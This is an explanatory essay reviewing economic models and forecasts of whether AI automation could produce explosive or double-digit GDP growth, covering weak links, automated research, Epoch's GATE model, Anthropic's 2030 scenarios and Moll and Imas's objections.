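In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which growth can't do without, from supplementary work. AI with enough computing power takes over all the bottleneck work, and output then grows in line with the supply of computing. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but their wages can't stay above the cost of the computing that could do the same work. If it costs $15 an hour to run an AI that does everything a particular lawyer does, clients have no financial reason to pay the lawyer $200. Labor's share of income falls toward zero, even if wages remain decent.

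In a later revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. Epoch's *GATE* (2025) simulates advances in computing, algorithms and automation together.

### AI that does research

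The standard account of how research produces growth is the semi-endogenous theory that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives its central equation, which one can rearrange as:

growth rate of technology = constant × researchers^λ ÷ technology^β

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti take λ = 1 and β = 3 from earlier work on the US economy. With those values, each doubling of technology makes the next equal gain eight times as hard (2³ = 8), so keeping growth steady takes eight times as many researchers.

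In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. A workforce that grows by 3% a year produces 1% growth in technology. If the workforce stops growing, technology growth fades toward zero. Rich countries have kept up steady progress partly by putting ever more people into research, which they can't do forever.

If AI did all the research instead, and the number of AI researchers grew by 20% a year, technology would grow by about 6.7% a year with the same values. That would be several times the historical rate, but steady.

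Growth accelerates only if research increases the supply of researchers. Suppose that doubling the level of technology lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 41%. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes about eight and a half months and the one after that six. An infinite number of doublings fits into about three years and five months, which is how a singularity arises in these models. With β = 3, each doubling cuts the growth rate by three-quarters, so growth slows toward zero.

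A similar loop may have operated for most of human history. Ord cites Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that, over the past million years, growth was roughly proportional to population size. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. The loop weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because firms can turn extra income into more computers much more directly than a country can turn it into more scientists.

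*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this spending in a model with several research sectors, where progress in one helps the others. Better software, for instance, might help engineers design faster chips, which let AI companies run more software research. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

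A version with a single sector shows how the loops combine. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology makes AI researchers 1% more efficient and raises output by x%, which raises the budget for computers by the same percentage. Growth accelerates if λ × (1 + x) is greater than β. With λ = 1 and β = 1.5, more efficient AI is not enough by itself, because the left side is only 1 when x is 0. If x is 0.6, the left side is 1.6 and growth accelerates.

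Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, complete automation of software research and just 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The result assumes that software research is completely automated, and it depends on how quickly ideas for better software get harder to find, on which the data are poor.

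In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI asks whether AI progress could speed itself up with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Earlier models of this process usually measured AI researchers by total quantity, so enough weak ones could match any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

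Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same computing over more tasks. Progress accelerates only if doubling cumulative research more than doubles both the supply of AI labor and the amount of research that the tasks that still need people allow.

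He estimates capability from the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months, and takes efficiency from earlier studies. On his central estimates, doubling total research yields 3.45 doublings of capability but only 1.07 of efficiency, barely above the threshold of 1. The 95% range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates without limit in 49% of his simulations. This never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happens in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of about ten. The model also leaves out the computing that AI companies need for experiments and for training new systems, either of which could slow the process.

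Ord has a more basic objection to the dates at which these models reach infinity. Growth can be faster than exponential and still never reach infinity. For example, if capability A improves at a rate proportional to A × log A instead of a power of A, it follows a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. A singularity also requires the time between one generation of AI and the next to shrink toward zero. If developers always need at least a month to build and test a new system, improvement can't become infinite in a finite time. These points make a literal singularity less likely, but they do little to address worries about the speed of change, because improvement could still be extremely fast.

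Faster AI research does not necessarily mean equally fast GDP growth, because laboratories still have to test new ideas. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, finds that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of its tasks AI can do, how well AI does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. AI's effect on the economy as a whole depends on the same three factors.

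### Weak links

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model in which AI gradually takes over tasks in both production and research. According to Jones and Tonetti's account, explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates both, but as long as machines can't do some tasks, those tasks can keep growth modest.

How much they limit growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The elasticity is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. For left and right shoes it is zero, because people need one of each whatever the prices. At 1, the larger quantity offsets the lower price, and the shares of spending stay the same. Below 1, an input that gets cheaper takes up a smaller share of spending. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food, which takes up a much smaller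 share of people's incomes now that it is plentiful.

With an elasticity of 0.5, the arithmetic is the same as for the average speed of a journey. Suppose someone drives for an hour and then takes a train for an hour. Making the train instantaneous would cut the journey to one hour and double the average speed, which is the most that improving the train could achieve. If the railway's workers then improved the road so that cars went twice as fast, the journey would take half an hour, and the average speed would be four times the original.

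The same happens in an economy where labor is the only other input. If half of all spending goes on tasks that become free, output doubles. If the people who used to do those tasks are equally good at the remaining ones and move to them, output quadruples. With s for the share of spending that becomes free and σ (sigma) for the elasticity:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

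The table gives the results for several elasticities. The last column spreads the gain, with workers moving, over 20 years.

| Elasticity | Share of spending that becomes free | Output if workers don't move | Output if workers move | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 5% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 18% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 7% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 26% |
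| 0.75 | 50% | 8 times | 16 times | 15% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | 58% |

Growth can be very fast despite weak links if AI takes over enough tasks in a short time. Weak links slow growth most when a large part of the economy still needs people. Charles Jones notes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate substantially only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

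Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. Most of the estimates they cite for substitution between labor and capital as a whole lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be no higher than the overall elasticity, because firms can also replace labor with capital by automating another task. In the table, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the gain from 27-fold to hundredfold.

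They also calculate that US GDP would rise by only about 2% if all the tasks software now does became free and unlimited. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and they assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If all cognitive labor, which they take to be a third of GDP, became free, output would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3.

That last figure leaves out most of the long-run gain because it assumes "no other changes", meaning that the former office workers do nothing else and firms invest no more than before. If the workers moved to the remaining jobs and were equally good at them, output would rise by almost half. If investment then restored the old ratio of capital to output, output would reach 2.7 times its original level. This is an upper estimate, since many accountants, for example, would not be good electricians, at least for a few years.

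### Looking for weak links in the data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize, looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. He argued that whether one occurs depends mainly on how well information can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, falling computer prices should eventually speed up productivity growth and raise capital's share of income. He concluded from his tests that a singularity was not near.

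Later figures are mixed. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the share of US business income that goes to capital rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as one would expect if machines were replacing people. But computers' share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This is good evidence that the computers firms have used so far are poor substitutes for other inputs, but weaker evidence about AI agents that can do a whole job.

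Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much of past growth came from automation. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. They estimate that in US private business, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth since then would not have happened.

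To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. For private business as a whole, the estimated share of tasks automated rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic", and their results are sensitive to it. If automation actually proceeded at half the estimated speed, the minimum gap between machines' and people's productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The historical finding may be right, but it needs a better source for the pace of automation.

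They then use the estimates to simulate the future. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950. Growth rises slowly, from 2% to only 2.5% in 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth is 6.1% by 2030 and 9.6% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The paper is a draft, and these numbers are from March 2026. By July, the fastest scenario had growth of 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The dates may be unreliable in any version. The March simulation starts from growth of 4.2% a year, about twice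 the actual rate, so the real economy is already behind the simulated one.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) observes that growth economists would have recognized every part of this model ten years ago. In the model, the main limit on growth is that the tasks machines haven't taken over depend on human labor, which improves by only 0.5% a year. Coey's most important objection is that this limit weakens if AI amounts to a new supply of digital workers, which firms can expand by investing. The objection is strong for software engineering, where AI already works in much this way, but its force is less clear for manual jobs.

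Coey also argues that companies will aim their research at whichever tasks are holding them back, whereas the model assumes that new ideas improve machines across all tasks. But companies have always had that incentive, and the historical data already include whatever they achieved. Coey's argument therefore requires AI to make such problems much easier to solve, which it may. He suggests that AI could help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, and either would change λ or β, which Jones and Tonetti hold fixed. He acknowledges that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them.

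### Arguments about explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti mention a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who both later worked on Epoch's model, among those that raise the possibility of explosive growth. The general argument starts from returns to scale. Twice as many factories with twice as many workers should produce about twice as much. But ideas don't need copying in the same way, since every factory in the world can use the same chemical formula. Doubling the workers, the factories and the stock of ideas therefore more than doubles output. This advantage has not led to runaway growth in modern times because higher output doesn't by itself make the human population grow. A population of AI workers could grow with output, and much faster than a human one.

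One objection to this argument is that some people will always want a human nurse, priest or violinist. This preference could eventually stop growth, but output could increase greatly first. If such work makes up 10% of spending, the elasticity is 0.5 and everyone moves into those jobs, the limit in the table is a hundred times present output. Another objection is that shortages of energy or land limit how large the economy can become. These shortages could matter much sooner if power stations and mines take longer to build than data centers.

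Another objection is that electricity and computers took over many tasks without a lasting acceleration in growth. Work by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, which Jones and Tonetti describe, helps explain how this can happen. Automating more tasks raises the share of income that goes to capital, while improving existing machines lowers it. If the two effects balance, growth can stay steady for a long time while machines take over more of the work. The past 150 years are therefore good evidence that partial automation doesn't cause explosive growth, but not evidence of what happens when hardly any tasks are left for people.

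Davidson considers the objection that no part of the economy has ever grown explosively. The closest case in Jones and Tonetti's data is computer and electronics manufacturing, where TFP grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017. This is well short of 30%, but it lasted three decades. It also fits the skeptics' account, because such rapid progress in one industry raised economy-wide growth only modestly.

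### Why the models give conditions instead of dates

In 1960 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that machines would soon replace all human labor. Economists who now write about the subject mostly avoid dates. Trammell and Korinek say they are surveying possibilities instead of predicting the future. A growth model can show what would follow from full automation, but the date has to come from elsewhere, usually a guess about AI.

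Even if economists knew when automation would happen, small errors in the other numbers would greatly change their growth forecasts. Jones and Tonetti combine the difficulty of finding ideas, the rate at which machines improve and capital's share of income into one number, Φ (phi), which measures how strongly growth feeds itself. If Φ is less than 1 and population grows by 1% a year, growth in income per person eventually settles at Φ ÷ (1 − Φ) percent a year. A Φ of 0.8 gives 4%, 0.9 gives 9%, and 0.95 gives 19%. If Φ is 1 or more, growth keeps accelerating.

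Their estimate is 0.95 for US private business and about 2 for the computer industry. Nobody can measure the difficulty of finding ideas, or the pace of automation since 1950, precisely enough to distinguish 0.9 from 1. The long-run growth rate is also a poor guide to the next few decades. In the simulation with the value of 0.95, growth approaches 19% a year in the long run but is still only 2.5% in 2075.

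Waiting for more data may not soon settle whether growth will explode. In the simulation that continues past patterns, Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, but falls to 0.5% a year if 3% of tasks always need people. Yet the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

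## The case for and against double-digit growth by 2040

Growth theory doesn't predict when most work will be automated, so anyone who expects double-digit growth by a particular year also has to estimate how fast AI will improve and spread. Several people at AI companies have done this in interviews and posts, and two recent models include explicit assumptions about both. Some economists doubt these forecasts even though they expect AI to become extremely capable.

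### What AI insiders have said

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". In February 2026 Dario Amodei said in the New York Times that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year. That August, Sholto Douglas advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, in a post that Elon Musk endorsed. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas quote all three statements in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) and argue that such growth is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

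Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Tyler Cowen in May 2025 that he expected growth of 3 to 5% a year, partly because large sectors such as health care would adopt AI slowly. On October 17, 2026, at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok, he said that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion, though he was not forecasting that it would. Reaching that level would require average growth of about 9% a year.

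Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) describes the $44 trillion as the forecast of an internal Anthropic model. The number matches the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, who say that their scenarios "are not predictions". Clark conceded that the figure "sounds very outlandish", but argued that it follows if the technology keeps getting better. He has become more confident about AI since 2025. In *Import AI 477* (2026), which contains the text of his lecture, he writes that the world is in the early stages of the singularity. But the lecture's GDP figure doesn't replace his forecast of 3 to 5%, because he gives no probability for it.

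Musk has lowered his growth predictions as the date has come closer. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* mentions his earlier prediction of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. In September 2026 Musk guessed that AI would raise US growth from about 2% to about 4% in 2027, "maybe even more", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). That is now close to what some outside economists expect. Gad Levanon, a labor economist, forecasts 3 to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

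| Person | Date | Growth | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 30% a year or more within a decade | Possibility |
| Clark | May 2025 | 3–5% a year | Forecast |
| Amodei | February 2026 | 10–15% a year | Possibility |
| Douglas | August 2026 | "Doublings" in the 2030s | Planning advice |
| Musk | September 2026 | About 4% in the US in 2027 | Forecast, which he calls a guess |
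| Clark | October 2026 | US GDP of $44 trillion by 2030 | Scenario |

The highest numbers in the table all come from statements of possibility, advice or scenarios, and the two forecasts are for 5% or less. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Douglas may well think fast growth is likely, but "could" is consistent with almost any probability.

### Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* links three calculations. The first converts spending on chips, data centers and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The second converts effective compute into automation. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute that runs the trained systems determines how many digital workers are available for each task. The third calculates the economy's total output, part of which pays for more chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

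With the default settings, world growth in Epoch AI's model reaches about 30% a year by 2035, though Ege Erdil, who helped build the model, says he does not personally predict that figure. Epoch's researchers were surprised by how little automation fast growth required. Epoch's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50 to 70% of tasks.

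The default path also has fast growth starting very early. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin point out that the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 on this path. World growth has lately been about 3%, and Musk's guess for the US in 2027 is 4%. If growth takes off much later than 2027, the mechanism could still be right, but there would be good reason to distrust the timing of the rest of the path.

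Part of the explanation is that a single imaginary planner decides how much the whole world saves and spends on AI, and in the model's default version knows in advance how well AI will work. Such a planner would start building enormous numbers of data centers right away. Real investors have to guess, and a wrong guess can bankrupt them. *GATE* has an optional setting in which the planner is uncertain about AI and learns from experience, and the researchers expect this to lower investment and slow automation. The model does include some obstacles, such as the cost of expanding capital quickly, limits on energy, and an optional fixed resource like land.

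Other simplifications push the model's growth estimates up or down. It leaves out all productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, which makes the estimates too low. It also doesn't distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks, so automating a plumber's work takes only more computing. In the model, shortages of training data don't slow AI down, and no new human tasks appear as old ones disappear. *On not feeling the AGI* also criticizes the model for leaving out regulatory, legal and social obstacles. These omissions are most serious for the next few years, when the model's default path is already far from reality.

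### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues cover a much shorter period, from 2026 to 2030, and a narrower kind of AI. Only cognitive work changes directly: management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62% of US workers. Five inputs define each scenario:

- the share of the economy's human tasks that AI affects;
- diffusion, the share of that work in which people or firms actually use AI;
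- the productivity gain on each piece of work done with AI;
- the split between automation, where AI replaces the worker, and augmentation, where it helps one;
- the number of new human tasks that appear for each task automated.

The first three determine the gain in TFP, much as in Acemoglu's calculation. In the substantial scenario at the start of 2030, AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of that work, and the gain is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, which means that the work costs about 36% less. Labor's share of income is 60%, so:

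0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%

The exact solution is 2.9%, yet GDP in this scenario is 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI. Most of the difference comes from investment. Automation shifts tasks from workers to machines, so firms want more machines, and the return on capital rises by 4.6%. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the return. The capital stock is therefore about 14% larger, which adds over 5% to output.

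The split between automation and augmentation doesn't affect TFP, but it strongly affects who gets the money. A lawyer who reviews a contract with AI's help still gets paid for the review, but if AI does the review alone, the whole payment goes to the owners of capital, even when the client saves little.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | An effect like the internet's | AI can do half of knowledge work, but people still do most of it without AI | AI does almost half of today's knowledge work, nearly all of it alone |
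| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| US GDP in 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Annual growth (2% without AI) | Less than 2.5% | About 4% | 15% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed, and those with jobs earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI. Pay in other occupations, such as nursing and construction, is 34% higher. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the scenarios, this outcome would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, followed by rapid adoption. The median answers in Anthropic's survey of US adults give results close to the substantial scenario.

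The three scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop in 2030. They also leave out most of the feedback from AI to research. In the model, AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, which increases the research budget. If GDP is 5% higher, research spending is too, and TFP growth rises from 1% a year to at most 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been. Korinek and colleagues call their estimates of this effect a likely lower bound.

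These omissions make the growth figures too low, but others make them too high, because the model leaves out recessions, financial crises, catastrophes and the further job losses caused when unemployed workers spend less. According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data, and more than one argued that AI could speed up technological progress more than the model allows.

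In the published version of his essay on AI and the economy, in the summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Charles Jones looks 25 to 30 years ahead and says that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He wrote the essay before Anthropic approached him, and since June 30 he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of the company. The essay doesn't contradict the 15% scenario, because the essay considers what might happen over decades and the scenario is meant to mark the far end of what might happen by 2030. Neither presents 15% as the growth rate Jones expects.

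### Moll and Imas's objection

Moll and Imas describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. They also accept that a standard undergraduate growth model can produce double-digit growth once machines replace labor. But they argue that such models depend on assumptions that are unlikely to be true in practice. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. Moll has also bet that US GDP per person won't grow by 15% in any year through 2033.

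They suggest starting with the level of GDP and asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years. Doubling GDP in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while growth of 16.6% a year would make the country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

This check is useful, but it weakens the forecast of double-digit growth "by 2040" less than it first appears to. Growth is unlikely to jump overnight. If it climbs steadily from 2% in 2026 to 10% in 2040, the economy ends up 2.3 times as large, compared with 1.9 times at a constant 4.7%. Only the first path reaches double digits, yet it leaves the economy just 23% or so larger in 2040 than the second. By contrast, 10% growth in every year from 2027 would make the economy 3.8 times as large. Even a steady climb that averages 4.7% over 15 years would end at a little over 7%. The dispute is therefore mainly about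 whether growth will accelerate early and stay high.

According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever AI automates, enough buyers and investment, no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value, and explosive technological growth from AI automating research. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17% of the time. The joint probability should be higher than that because the assumptions aren't independent. AI good enough to automate research would also be easier for ordinary firms to use.

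### How fast firms automate

The first assumption is the most important, because the same amount of automation can produce very different growth rates depending on how quickly it happens. Suppose AI makes 30% of all work free, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and displaced workers are equally good at the remaining jobs. Output then doubles under the weak-links formula. If the change takes four years, growth from this source alone averages 19.5% a year, close to what Epoch found for the same amount of automation. If it takes 15 years, growth from this source averages 4.9% a year, which is roughly Moll and Imas's baseline.

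In the extreme scenario, AI also does about 30% of all human work by 2030, since it does almost half of the work in occupations that employ 62% of workers. GDP rises by 32%, much less than doubling, because AI's work still costs something and many displaced workers are unemployed or looking for new occupations. Growth still reaches 15% because the gain happens over a short time.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that growth could be fast because of returns to scale, because an AI workforce could expand quickly, and because output would jump sharply if automation happened over a short period. A worker takes about 20 years to raise and train, while a company can start another copy of an AI system as soon as it has a free computer. An agent that can read a firm's documents and learn its software should also need less preparation than earlier business technology. Electric motors were of limited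 use until factory owners rebuilt their factories, but an AI agent can use the same email and spreadsheets as the staff.

However, much of a firm's knowledge isn't in documents. Peter McCrory of Anthropic has said that firms need to invest in reorganizing their data and giving AI the right context before it makes much difference to them. Zhao reports that McCrory described large companies as held back by their structure and by internal barriers to sharing data. His view is notable because Anthropic, as an AI company, has an incentive to tell customers that adoption is easy.

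EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports an argument by Imas and co-authors that the timing of AI's economic effects may depend on two thresholds: when AI can do individual tasks well, and when it can coordinate work within firms. An insurer might have AI that assesses damage, checks policies and writes letters, and still need people to decide which claims deserve a second look and who is responsible when the assessment is wrong. Until AI can also handle that coordination, a company can save some hours of work but can't redesign the whole business.

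In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) goes further and argues that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That seems right for the first year or two after any breakthrough. The argument is weaker for 2040, because 14 years gives firms time to reorganize and gives new firms, without old habits, time to replace them. Given how large firms behave, 30% of all work looks unlikely to be automated within four years. Automating that much within 15 years looks quite possible, and would be enough for unusually fast growth, though not for double digits by itself.

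### What people spend money on

The second assumption concerns spending. Each industry counts toward GDP growth in proportion to its share of total spending, and in an economy with weak links, that share shrinks as the industry's products get cheaper. Moll and Imas list several things people could spend on instead: messy jobs that AI can't fully do, "relational" goods that people want a human to provide, scarce physical inputs, and anything else that consumers want and firms can't make without people.

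The effect can be large within a few years. Suppose automated industries account for 30% of spending and their output grows by 50% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. GDP growth is then 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 2, or 16.4%. But with an elasticity of 0.5, prices in the automated industries fall faster than sales rise, so their share of spending shrinks. After five years, that share is only 6% and GDP growth is down to 4.8%, even though the automated industries' output is still growing by 50% a year.

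Double-digit growth can therefore last only if automation keeps spreading to the tasks that people now spend more on. Anthropic's model leaves out robots, and this omission matters most here, because by 2030 a larger share of income in the extreme scenario would go to construction, care and other physical work. Growth could continue if robots became good at that work in the early 2030s, but would otherwise slow sharply after the first burst.

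*GATE* is a weak test of this assumption because it doesn't allow for people changing what they buy as they get richer, and it has only limited flexibility in how tasks, capital and natural resources replace one another. A household whose income triples won't eat three times as much food or use three times as much accounting. It may instead want more attention from doctors and teachers and a larger house in a good neighborhood, but AI can't make more land there.

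Physical inputs could also limit AI itself. Analysts at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict future events, name energy, chip supplies and the pace of data-center construction among the constraints on its spread, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). More money can ease all of these constraints, but power stations and chip factories take years to build.

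Moll and Imas note that GDP may also miss some of the benefits of AI. Someone who gets free legal advice from a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500 is better off, but GDP no longer includes the $500 fee. Korinek and colleagues likewise don't count the value of what AI does for people at home. Living standards could therefore rise faster than GDP, but the uncounted gains would not contribute to double-digit GDP growth.

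For the 2030s, the objection about spending is stronger than the one about slow adoption, because it would apply even if every office adopted AI immediately.

### Buyers and investors

The third assumption is that someone buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. The worry that there won't be enough buyers is old. Martin Ford argues in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (quoted in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*) that workers and customers are largely the same people, so an economy that automates most jobs destroys the market for its own products.

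Money that firms no longer pay in wages still goes to someone. In the extreme scenario, total labor income in 2030 is about $20 trillion, almost the same as it would have been without AI, and the owners of capital get nearly all of the extra $11 trillion in income. They can spend it on themselves or invest it. Demand falls short only if they try to save more than firms want to invest. This happens in recessions, and a rapid wave of layoffs could cause one, but governments and central banks have ways to respond. Anthropic's model leaves out such slumps, so it can't show how well those responses would work.

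The second half of the assumption looks harder to satisfy. In the extreme scenario, capital's yearly income rises from about $13.4 trillion to $24.3 trillion. Under the rule linking the supply of capital to its return, the return rises by only about 16%, so the capital stock has to grow by 56% to make up the rest. At the model's ratio of capital to output, that means roughly $65 trillion of extra buildings, machines and computers, about twice what the US now produces in a year.

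Nearly all of the scenario's divergence from normal growth comes after 2027, so the extra investment would have to fit into a little more than three years. That is around $20 trillion a year, about three times the country's current total investment. Foreign savers could finance part of it, but the capital would still have to be built. This estimate is rough because the model has only one kind of capital. Even so, it is a reason to agree with the reviewers who called the extreme scenario a thought experiment, at least for 2030. The same investment would be much more manageable over 10 or 15 years.

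The supply rule is based on a model by Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo in which the economy takes decades to adjust fully. Korinek and colleagues therefore halve the response, but even half may be too much for four years. If investors supplied less capital, the return on it would rise further and output would grow more slowly.

Other work also finds that saving can decide the outcome. In a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, growth under automation is either 11.7% or 2.2% a year depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). Under the simple formula for a fully automated economy, if a dollar of capital still produces 40 cents a year and depreciation is 5%, growth of 2.2% requires a saving rate of 18%, and growth of 11.7% requires 42%. The owners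 of capital tend to be rich and to save a lot, so a shift of income toward them would raise saving, but more than doubling the present US rate of about 20% would be a very large change.

### Cyberattacks and rules

Moll and Imas's fourth assumption is that AI causes no cyber incidents that destroy economic value. Taken literally, this is too strict. An attack that shut down a tenth of the US economy for a month would be a disaster, but it would cost about 0.8% of a year's GDP, and most of the lost output would return once systems were running again. Attacks would hold growth at 5% a year instead of 10% only if the share of output lost to them kept rising by about four percentage points every year.

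Attacks are more likely to slow growth by making people cautious. A bank that has lost customers' money to a hijacked AI agent will give the next agent fewer permissions, and its competitors will probably do the same. Governments may also regulate AI. In Bangkok, Clark himself called for "unusual and serious rules" for AI, Reuters reported. Regulation is one of nine counterarguments that Erdil and Besiroglu consider. They find most of the nine unlikely to be decisive, but they aren't highly confident that growth will explode. Regulation could be a bigger obstacle to 15% growth in 2030 than to 10% in 2040, since countries that restricted AI would have ten more years to see what happened in those that didn't.

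### AI that automates research

The last assumption is that AI automates research and so makes technology grow explosively. Anthropic's extreme scenario is a counterexample to the claim that double-digit growth always requires this. Growth in that scenario reaches 15% with almost no contribution from new ideas outside AI, because firms automate so much existing work so quickly. The scenario probably requires AI that improves itself, so research on AI has to speed up, but research on batteries, medicines and materials does not. Moll and Imas's claim is more plausible if it is about growth that stays above 10%, because once firms have automated the work that AI can do, something else has to keep output rising.

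How much research could add to growth depends on how much AI speeds it up. In Korinek and colleagues' equation, ideas get harder to find at nearly the same rate as in Jones and Tonetti. If AI doubled the effective amount of research in every field, technology would be about 7% more advanced after five years than otherwise, which adds a little over one percentage point a year to growth. If AI multiplied research by ten, technology would be about 45% more advanced, and the extra growth in output per worker could exceed 7 points a year once investment caught up. Of the two, only the tenfold increase could bring double-digit growth within reach.

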